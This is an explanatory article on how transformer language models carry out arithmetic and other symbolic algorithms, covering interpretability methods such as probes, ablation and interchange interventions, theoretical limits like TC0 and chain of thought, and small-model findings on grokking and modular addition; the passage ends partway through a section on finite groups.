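# How transformer language models learn and carry out symbolic algorithms, and how far small-model findings hold in large models

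## What it means for a transformer to run an algorithm

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and it writes by repeating this prediction. Nobody programs arithmetic into it, yet a capable model completes "27+48=" with 75. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, study how it does this. Training might have produced a procedure for adding, a store of memorized sums, or a mix of rough rules that together happen to give the right number.

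### Three routes to 75

To add 27 and 48 by the column method taught in schools, we start with the right column. There, 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the left column, 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 75. The same few rules work for numbers of any length.

A system that recalls the answer performs none of these steps. If it has seen "27+48=75" often enough, it can store the two numbers with their sum, and a table of 8,100 entries covers every sum of two two-digit numbers.

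Combining a rough size estimate with a last-digit rule also gives the correct sum of 27 and 48. The number 27 lies between 25 and 29, and 48 lies between 45 and 49, so the sum lies between 70 and 78. A number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 ends in 5, and only 75 meets both conditions. The method works for any pair of two-digit numbers, because adding two bands of five consecutive numbers always gives nine consecutive possible sums, no two of which share a last digit. It requires remembering 324 facts about sizes and 100 about last digits.

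So neither one correct answer nor a perfect score on all 8,100 two-digit sums can distinguish the three. Part of the difficulty is that the word "algorithm" is broad. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual definition, a finite set of rules or operations for turning inputs into outputs, and a big enough table meets it. A symbolic algorithm is, more narrowly, a finite procedure whose rules apply to symbols according to their role, so that it works for every permitted input. For example, column addition treats a 7 in the tens column just as it treats a 7 in the units column. A heuristic is a rule that uses a partial pattern in the input and is right only for some inputs, or only in combination with other rules.

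Further inputs can distinguish the three. Suppose the size estimate gets coarser as numbers grow, with bands of fifty for three-digit numbers. The model could then place 327 + 448 only between 700 and 798. Ten numbers in that range end in 5, so the model would tend to write 765 or 785 instead of 775, getting the last digit right but missing by a multiple of ten. A model that relies on recall would instead fail on pairs that were absent from training. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that gets most of them right is unlikely to be looking up whole sums. For large models, it is hard to check directly which sums appeared in training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found little exact overlap between four- and six-digit test sums and the public data from the last stages of one model's training, but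 could not rule out that the sums had appeared in the much larger body of text used earlier.

Rare inputs can also reveal that a model has learned a rule that only approximates column addition. Quirke and Barez studied a one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) cites a sum that this model got wrong, 77778 + 22222 = 100000, in which a carry from the rightmost column has to travel through every column. Random test sums almost never contain such a long chain of carries.

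Even so, a good enough patchwork can imitate column addition on any finite test. Researchers can instead look inside the model for the carry, an intermediate quantity that column addition has and the other two methods lack. If the model uses column addition, changing only the carry should change the answer in one specific way.

### From "27+48=" to an answer

A model first splits text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary, and models differ in how they split numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. For that model, "27+48=" is four tokens: 27, +, 48 and =. Google's Gemma-2 splits numbers into digits. A model with one token for 27 doesn't receive the 2 and the 7 separately, so it has to recover the digits before it can add by columns.

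A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and carries it through the layers at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the results of all the layers so far.

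A layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token position to another. In this example, they can bring what the model has encoded about 27 and 48 to the "=" position, where it makes its prediction. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the vector and adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it responds. One neuron might respond when the two numbers end in 7 and 8, and raise the score of every answer that ends in 5. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "=" into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and it outputs 75 if that token has the highest logit.

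A forward pass is one trip through the model's layers, and it produces one token. The designers fix the number of layers before training (GPT-3 has 96), so the model uses as many layers to answer 27 + 48 as to produce the first digit of a forty-digit sum. Within a pass, each layer can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones. A chain of steps in which each depends on the one before must therefore fit within the model's depth. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs and experiments that link the number of reasoning steps a model can perform without writing them out to its number of layers.

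A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. When it writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1", those tokens join its input, and the next forward pass can read the carry from them. Each written token adds another pass that can use the results of earlier ones. A model that does column addition in its chain of thought may use a quite different method when it has to answer immediately, so the two cases need to be examined separately.

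### What, how and in which hardware

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. In the example, the system computes the sum of two whole numbers. Column addition, recall, and the estimate with its last-digit rule are competing accounts of the procedure. In a transformer, the hardware is the particular heads, neurons, and directions in the residual stream that carry out the procedure.

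Accuracy scores provide evidence about the first level, and a list of important neurons provides evidence about the third. The second level is harder to study, and Eberle and colleagues argue that research has neglected it in favour of raw performance and isolated mechanisms. Researchers who have looked inside similar models also still disagree about this level. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", while Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, conclude that they represent numbers on a helix and combine them with a single "Clock" algorithm. Eberle and colleagues suggest that progress at this level requires tasks that are complex enough to support a specific hypothesis but have a known correct strategy to compare against. Addition is such a task, which partly explains why so much of the detailed work is about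 it.

### Reading a model and changing it

The least invasive tool is the probe, a simple predictor trained to read some quantity from a model's activations (the values it computes as it runs). Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and position of Llama3-8B. These probes predicted the answer to a sum accurately only at the final position, from about layer 16 on. Dalton's probes could read the carry from Olmo-3-7B, an open model, at every layer tested.

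A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, the carry in addition is 1 exactly when the last digits add up to more than 9. If a vector contains the last digits 7 and 8, a probe can add them itself and output a carry that the model never computed.

Ablation tests use. The researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with its average over many prompts, and looks at what the model can no longer do. The same operation gives a measure for a circuit, a subset of components that is claimed to produce the model's behaviour on a task: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues calculate this circuit faithfulness as

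faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is a performance score and "nothing" is the score with every component ablated. If the full model scores 1.0, the circuit 0.84 and the fully ablated model 0.2, faithfulness is 0.64 / 0.8, or 0.8. Their own arithmetic circuit reached 0.96. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, warn that researchers often define the measure ad hoc, some counting only components that help with the task and others any component that affects it. And even a perfect score locates the work without saying how it gets done. A lookup table has a faithful circuit too.

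Activation patching is a gentler intervention than ablation because the values it inserts are ones the component actually takes on some input, unlike an arbitrary constant. Researchers run the model on two prompts and copy some of the activations from the second run into the first. Nikankin and colleagues did this with pairs such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", patching one MLP or attention head at a time, and measured how much each patch shifted probability from the first answer to the second.

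### Swapping the carry

Patching becomes a test of a procedure when a proposed algorithm predicts the exact output that the swap should produce. This is an interchange intervention. The quantity of interest rarely fills a whole vector, so the swap has to be confined to a part of it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the update as

h = h_o + R(R^T h_c − R^T h_o)

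Here h_o is the vector from the original prompt and h_c is the vector from the other, "counterfactual" prompt. The columns of the matrix R are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the part of the space where the quantity is supposedly stored. Multiplying a vector by R^T gives its coordinates along those directions. The bracket is the difference between the two vectors' coordinates, and multiplying by R turns that difference into a vector that is added to h_o. The parts of h_o perpendicular to the chosen directions stay the same.

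For example, let h_o = (1, 4) and h_c = (0, 9), and suppose the first number is the carry, so that R is the single column (1, 0). The readings are 1 and 0, and the difference is −1. The new vector is therefore (0, 4), which has the carry from h_c and the 4 from h_o.

For example, the original prompt could be 27 + 48, which has a carry of 1, and the counterfactual could be 31 + 52, which has a carry of 0. If the model does column addition and the swap changes only the carry, the units digit is still 5 and the tens digit becomes 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, so the model should answer 65. Swapping in the whole counterfactual would give 83, and swapping in only its last digit would give 73. Recalling a memorized sum would not give 65 because it is not the answer to either prompt, and estimating the size of the two sums would give answers in the seventies and eighties.

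Researchers do not know R in advance. A method called distributed alignment search freezes the model's weights and adjusts R until swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. The score is the share of new pairs on which the prediction holds, and it is sometimes very high. Feucht and colleagues, for example, swapped the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer to December. At the right point in Llama-3.1-8B, such swaps succeeded more than 95% of the time.

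This method has worked much less well on the carry. Mueller and colleagues got the predicted answer in at most 65% of cases for Llama-3.1, which they call only faint signs of success, and did no better than chance for Gemma-2. Dalton tried it on 64 pairs while Olmo-3-7B was writing out its working. The complete predicted answer appeared in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of the model's final training and in 12.5% at the end, although probes read the carry about equally well at both stages. These results don't rule out a carry in these models. Dalton notes that the computation may be spread over many places or take a form that a swap along straight directions cannot isolate, or that the intervention may have been in the wrong place.

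A successful interchange test can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) allowed the search slightly more freedom than usual, and it found a "carry" in Llama-3.1-8B: swapping in the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But deleting the two-dimensional space that the search had found lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They argue that the search had combined two unrelated directions: one that happens to differ between sums with and without a carry, and one that shifts the answer by ten when the model's activations are moved along it. The same method worked for shifts other than ten, which no method of carrying would produce. In another model, it "found" a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Passing an interchange test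 is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a carry. The claim is much safer if removing the carry also damages addition, although other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

The choice of prompts also limits what a swap can show. In the intervention experiments of *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), changing the components for the units digit changed only the units digit of the answer, which fits a digit-by-digit procedure. But the prompts included no sums that require a carry, such as 27 + 48, so the experiments did not test how the model handles carries.

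### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof can show that some setting of a transformer's weights lets it add numbers of any length, or that no setting does with a given number of layers. The proof covers even inputs that nobody will ever test. But proving that a setting exists doesn't show whether training will find it.

In a controlled study, the researcher trains a small transformer from scratch on one task with a known correct procedure. Since the researcher chooses every training example, they can easily rule out recall of whole answers by testing the model on sums held back from training. A small model is also easier to analyze completely. The main weakness of this approach is that its findings may not hold in larger models. Elhage and colleagues hoped to find patterns that carry over, but they began with models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and Nikankin and colleagues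 later found most of the arithmetic in the MLPs.

Interventions in pretrained models, which are trained on general text, avoid that step. They can show that a component or direction affects the answer in the system people care about, on the prompts tested. Those prompts are usually short sums, and Nikankin et al., Mueller et al. and Sutter et al. all kept only the ones that the model already answered correctly. The resulting accounts therefore describe how a model succeeds more than why it fails.

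Behavioural tests need no access to a model's internals, so they also work on commercial models that outsiders can only query. They are better at refuting the claim that a model runs an algorithm than at confirming it. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Lin and co-workers in which models did well on arithmetic problems of a fixed form, but their performance collapsed when the premises came in random order, which shows that the models were not following the general rule. If the models had passed, they might still have been using a wider set of heuristics.

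Labelled reasoning traces, in which each written step has a judgement attached, show whether the model wrote a carry, whether the carry was correct, and where the first mistake came. Labels alone cannot establish whether those steps reflect the computation that produced the answer, but intervening on the text can help. Dalton blocked the model's attention to the statements about carries in its own working. In the fully trained version, this disturbed the later steps and the answer more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. The model was therefore using the written carries to some extent, even though swaps of the internal carry had mostly failed.

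## What theory says transformers can compute and learn

Three questions about a transformer and an algorithm can have different answers: whether some setting of the weights would carry out the algorithm, whether training would find such a setting, and whether a given trained model uses the algorithm. Parity is the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Researchers can write weights that compute it exactly, but models trained on examples often fail on strings with more 1s than any they saw in training. A model that gets short strings right may be flipping a stored bit at every 1, or counting the 1s and checking whether the total is even.

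### Programs in the form of a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed a small programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program handles its whole input at once, as sequences with one value per position. It starts with the tokens and their positions, numbered from 0. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every value, work on each position separately and correspond to the MLP. Only select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head, can move information between positions. Select checks every pair of positions and records which ones meet a condition. Aggregate then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it, or a copy of the value if only one was selected.

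To reverse "cat", the program first needs the length of the string. It marks position 0 with a 1 and the others with 0, and every position selects all three and averages them. The result is 1/3, so the length is 3. Each position then computes length − position − 1, the number of the position opposite, and selects the letter found there:

| Position | Opposite position | Selects c (0)? | Selects a (1)? | Selects t (2)? | Receives |
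|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no | no | yes | t |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | a |
| 2 | 0 | yes | no | no | c |

The output is "tac". Nothing in the program depends on which letters the string contains or how many there are, so this is a symbolic algorithm. It needs two layers because the second selection uses the length that the first one produced. (RASP in this form describes a transformer whose positions can all see the whole input. In most language models, a position sees only itself and what came before.)

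Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers of the size that each program calls for. Their best reversal model was 99.99% accurate, and with one layer instead of two, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. The second-layer attention head matched the program's selection of opposite positions, but the first-layer head attended mostly to the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly, so the model had apparently learned another way to compute the length. For sorting, the RASP program needs two layers, yet one-layer models averaged 99.0% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each token of a small alphabet occurred and reading the sorted order off the counts. A RASP program therefore shows that a certain number of layers is enough for a task, but training may find a solution that uses fewer.

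### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then builds an MLP for each elementwise operation and an attention head for each select-aggregate pair, and places them in layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and finally fills in the weight matrices. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", which for "xacx" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions: twelve for the input, one that marks whether the current token is "x", and one for the fraction.

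Researchers know how a compiled model works, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds the right mechanism. Lindner and colleagues regard such tests as a minimum bar, because compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. A compiled sorting model lost some of this tidiness when they compressed it into a smaller residual stream, training only the compression matrix and penalising any departure from the original layer outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones (1 means the same direction) stayed around 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store that position as a single number. It sorted in roughly the same way, but anyone looking for the original encoding would have missed it.

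*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) added loops, with a compiler that produces a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. The compiler writes the MLP as a list of rules. For example, one rule in a parity program in effect records "odd" at a position if that position has not finished and holds a 0, and its left neighbour has finished with an odd count. The addition program uses two more layers than the longer number has digits. The compiled model got every sampled sum right, with numbers of up to 50 digits. Transformer weights can therefore implement exact addition, provided that the number of layers can grow with the input.

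### What fits in one forward pass

Ordinary language models have a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that, without a chain of thought, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0, assuming log precision. Log precision means that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to point to any position, which takes 11 bits for 2,048 tokens.

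TC0 is a class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve (circuits in the computer science sense, not the model components of the previous section). Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and it can take any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same for all inputs. TC0 therefore contains the problems that many simple processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), describes the usual proof that transformers can solve only problems in TC0, which replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. The resulting circuit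 has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends this limit to transformers with far higher numerical precision than anyone could use in practice.

Addition fits within this limit, although the school method works through the columns one at a time. A carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right has digits that add up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. A circuit can check this for all columns at once. In the earlier example of 77778 + 22222, the rightmost column adds up to 10 and the other four add up to 9, so the circuit can determine that the carry reaches the front of the number without working through the columns in sequence. A fixed-depth model that added numbers of any length in one pass therefore could not be handling one column per layer. It would need a parallel method like this one,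 which still uses carries but doesn't compute them one by one from right to left.

The limit appears to rule out some problems. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given string. These results depend on TC0 being smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The results are also asymptotic, meaning that they apply only once inputs pass some unspecified length, so a real model may solve every instance that fits in its input window.

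### Shortcuts through an automaton

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Computing parity takes two states, "even" and "odd". Simulating an automaton step by step takes one step per symbol, but Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that transformers with few layers can get the same result through shortcuts that take fewer sequential steps.

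One shortcut treats each symbol as a rule for changing the state. For parity, 0 leaves the state alone and 1 swaps it. Two neighbouring rules combine into one, so "10" swaps the state and "11" leaves it alone. Combining neighbours in pairs reduces eight rules to four, then two, then one, so eight symbols take three rounds and a thousand take ten. Parity also has a shorter route, which is to count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even. Some automata probably have no shortcut of fixed depth, because if they all did, TC0 would equal a class called NC1, which most theorists think is larger.

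A transformer can give an automaton's answer on every string without working through the automaton's states in order, which makes the transformer's algorithm harder to find. A researcher who expects the state after the fifth symbol to appear one layer later than the state after the fourth could find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model relies on rough heuristics.

### What written steps add

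A chain of thought loosens the limit by adding forward passes, and how much it helps depends on how many tokens the model may write. If that number grows only logarithmically with input length, log-precision transformers remain inside TC0, according to results collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that transformers can simulate any finite automaton with a number of steps proportional to the input length. With a number of steps polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

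The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote, and whether it moved left or right. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs from these tokens. It adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last step the machine took at that position, and reads the symbol it wrote there.

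The construction makes some unusual assumptions. Attention has to go only to the best-matching positions, in equal shares, a position can't attend to itself, and each layer can rescale a chosen part of the vector separately. Other results relax some of these assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with only a fixed number of bits per value can simulate a circuit with T gates by writing T steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and log precision can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps.

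However, the number of tokens the model must write can be impractically large. If a method takes n² steps on an input of n tokens, a 1,000-token input requires a million written tokens. The theorems also don't establish whether a model trained on human text will write the steps that the proof requires.

### Which programs training finds

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to perform correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training (length generalisation) if a short RASP-L program solves the task. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that leaves out operations that seem hard to learn, including some kinds of arithmetic on positions.

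*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated tokens as tasks that should be easy, and addition, parity, and copying a string with repeats as tasks that should be hard. Repeats matter because a model can copy "cat" by finding the letter it has just written and taking the next one. This rule fails for "banana", where "a" is followed by "n" twice and by the end of the word once. Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to find ways to improve length generalisation, and report the first strong results on parity and addition for transformers trained from scratch.

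The conjecture is informal in places. Shaw and colleagues point out that it relies on intuition to exclude certain programs, such as the one that solves parity by counting. A task counts as "hard" merely because nobody knows a suitable RASP-L program for it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether short programs are necessarily easy to learn. It argues that a small transformer might find one by chance, but a large transformer starts out as a chaotic mixture of computations.

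C-RASP, a later language, makes the idea more formal. Its programs count how many positions so far meet a condition, and they add and compare such counts. It corresponds to a temporal logic with counting, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that softmax transformers can express everything in that logic. Checking whether brackets of a single kind balance should be easy on this account. The program counts opening and closing brackets up to each position, and accepts the string if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. Parity should be hard, and C-RASP is defined precisely enough to prove that no program computes it. Roughly, the result of a fixed set of comparisons can change only a limited number of times as the number of 1s grows, whereas parity changes with every additional 1.

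Shaw and colleagues looked more closely at why training fails on parity. They ran three compiled programs on strings of up to 20 symbols and recorded an execution trace, the values of all variables before and after each part of each layer. They then trained the MLP to reproduce these values, keeping the other compiled weights fixed, and tested the model on strings of 21 to 40 symbols.

| Program | Method | Where the trace-trained model failed |
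|---|---|---|
| Sum + Modulo | counts the 1s, then checks whether the total is even | strings with more 1s than any in training |
| Sequential (Absolute) | passes a parity bit along, finding the neighbour by its position number | strings longer than any in training |
| Sequential (Relative) | passes a parity bit along, finding the neighbour as "one to the left" | nowhere |

They could predict these failures without training anything, by deleting from each program every rule and condition that made no difference on the training strings. The stripped programs failed in the same places. A training set of short strings doesn't determine what a counting program should do with a total of 30. So detailed supervision can teach an algorithm that generalises, but only if the training set covers every rule the algorithm needs. The task was also easier than ordinary training because the attention heads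 were already correct.

When Shaw and colleagues trained whole transformers on inputs and answers alone, every variant behaved like the counting program, which has 31 rules. The relative program, which generalises perfectly, has only 7 in its stripped form. If training favours simple programs, the number of rules is not the relevant measure of simplicity. The counting program needs only one layer, and Shaw and colleagues note that the models seemed to learn the method with the fewest layers.

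### Circuits of any depth

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a tiny transformer that evaluates nested logical expressions of any depth. It applies one layer repeatedly, and in each pass it counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts and replaces each with its value. For ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the first pass evaluates both inner brackets and leaves (1 AND 1), and the second gives 1. The TC0 limit doesn't apply, because the number of passes grows with the depth of the expression.

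In the 280-parameter hand-set version, Ito and colleagues chose the weights that count brackets and direct attention. They trained the MLP separately to reproduce a small truth table, though they note that a fixed lookup would also work. They prove that this version evaluates every fully bracketed expression correctly.

The trained version starts from random weights and learns only from expressions of depth 1 and 2. Training succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on logical expressions, 10 of 10 on arithmetic modulo 10, and 9 of 10 on ListOps, a task with nested operations such as taking the largest of several digits. The successful models solved all 100 test problems at every depth tested, from 3 to 30. A standard looped transformer trained the same way fell to 50–61% accuracy on logical expressions at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%.

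The architecture already contains most of the algorithm, so its success doesn't show that transformers in general learn to evaluate expressions. It adds up bracket counts, picks out the deepest parts, protects the rest from change, and stops when no brackets remain. The model has to learn which symbols count as brackets, which kinds of token should attend to which, and what each small operation evaluates to. The standard looped model, which lacks these built-in steps, failed. The architecture also requires the brackets to be written out, and Ito and colleagues say that it doesn't directly support long addition with carries.

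### Why a theorem cannot identify a model's procedure

Classes such as TC0 group problems, so knowing that a problem belongs to one doesn't show which procedure a model uses to solve it. Parity is in TC0 whether a model counts the 1s or combines symbols in pairs, and a proof that some weights carry out one method doesn't rule out the other. Length generalisation doesn't identify the method either, since two different correct methods would both work on longer inputs. Even Ito and colleagues' trained models, which never made a mistake in testing, often had attention weights that differed from the hand-set ones. The evidence that Shaw and colleagues' ordinary models count the 1s is also indirect, because it rests on the models failing where a counting program would fail.

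Theory supplies candidate procedures that are specific enough to test by intervention. If a model solves parity by counting, replacing an internal count of 3 with 4 should flip its answer, while replacing it with 5 should leave the answer unchanged. If the model instead passes along a parity bit, there should be no such count to replace, and flipping the bit at any position should flip the answer.

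## Small transformers trained on arithmetic

Researchers have tested a proposed procedure most thoroughly on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1. Each number is a single token, so there are no digits or carries. The tokens initially carry no information about the numbers they represent, so the network has to learn from examples how the numbers relate.

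### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input is three tokens, a, b and "=", and it gives its answer at the "=" position. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, and the layer has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

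A small transformer trained on addition soon memorized its training examples, getting them all right but doing badly on other pairs. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

The procedure that the model ended up with treats addition as rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding b means rotating by a further angle wb. The model can find the resulting point from the sines and cosines of the two separate angles:

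cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The model then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the maximum. The model adds up each candidate's scores over several frequencies w.

The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7 shows why it needs more than one. Here the score is cos(2πk(8 − c)/7), and the right answer is 1 (the totals use unrounded scores):

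| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the next-highest answers score 0.623. With both frequencies, the scores are 2 and 0.401. The k = 2 circle arranges the numbers in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 1 on that circle, 4 and 5, are far from it on the k = 1 circle. Using more than one frequency helps much more for modulus 113, where a single frequency would give the next-highest answers a score of 0.998.

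Nanda and colleagues found this procedure by analyzing the model's weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors for the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present, and the later parts of the model used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The five cosine scores together accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's logits.

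They then checked by ablation that the model depended on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was, if anything, making the predictions worse. When they deleted the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five frequencies, the model did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

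### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also used the five key frequencies to retrace the model's progress through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after removing all frequencies except these five from the logits, so it falls as the model learns the rotation procedure. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five key frequencies. It stays low while the model relies on memorized sums and rises as the model comes to depend on rotation.

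For the first 1,400 epochs, the model memorized the training sums. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The model was building the rotation procedure, but its memorized sums still interfered with its answers on new pairs. Test accuracy jumped only when the memorized sums were removed, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, drove this removal because rotation needs smaller weights than a table of sums does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the models never grokked. With enough training data, test accuracy improved without the delay.

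A model can therefore contain a table and a procedure at the same time, and its test accuracy may barely reflect the procedure for thousands of epochs. However, these measures can't be used for forecasting because they require the final model's frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when test accuracy will jump.

It's debatable whether rotation counts as a symbolic algorithm. One rule covers all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% the model never saw in training. But the model has memorized where each of the 113 numbers belongs on each circle, and the rule doesn't determine where a new number would go.

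### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the Clock and argued that a small change to the architecture leads to a different one. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight. The Clock has to multiply quantities that come from a and b, such as cos(wa) and cos(wb). Ordinary attention offers a way to do that, whereas constant attention can only average the two numbers' vectors.

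On a clock face, 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 6 + 8 all equal 2, and the midpoint of each pair of points lies on the straight line from 1 to 7. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so a model can add two numbers by finding the line closest to their midpoint. The procedure is called Pizza because the regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

The Pizza breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 4 + 10 also comes to 2, but the midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the clock. So is the midpoint of 1 and 7, which add up to 8. A modulus of 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. In the formula for the Pizza's score, this appears as an extra factor:

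Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer's score therefore depends on the distance between a and b in the Pizza but not in the Clock. It did depend on that distance in the model with constant attention. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this model's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for 75%. The model's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. The model with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

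### Other groups, and one template for all of them

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an identity element that changes nothing (0 for addition), and an inverse that undoes each element. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a method that would work for any finite group. They mainly studied the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the order of two rearrangements can change the result.

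The method assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. To score a candidate c, it multiplies the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This total is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

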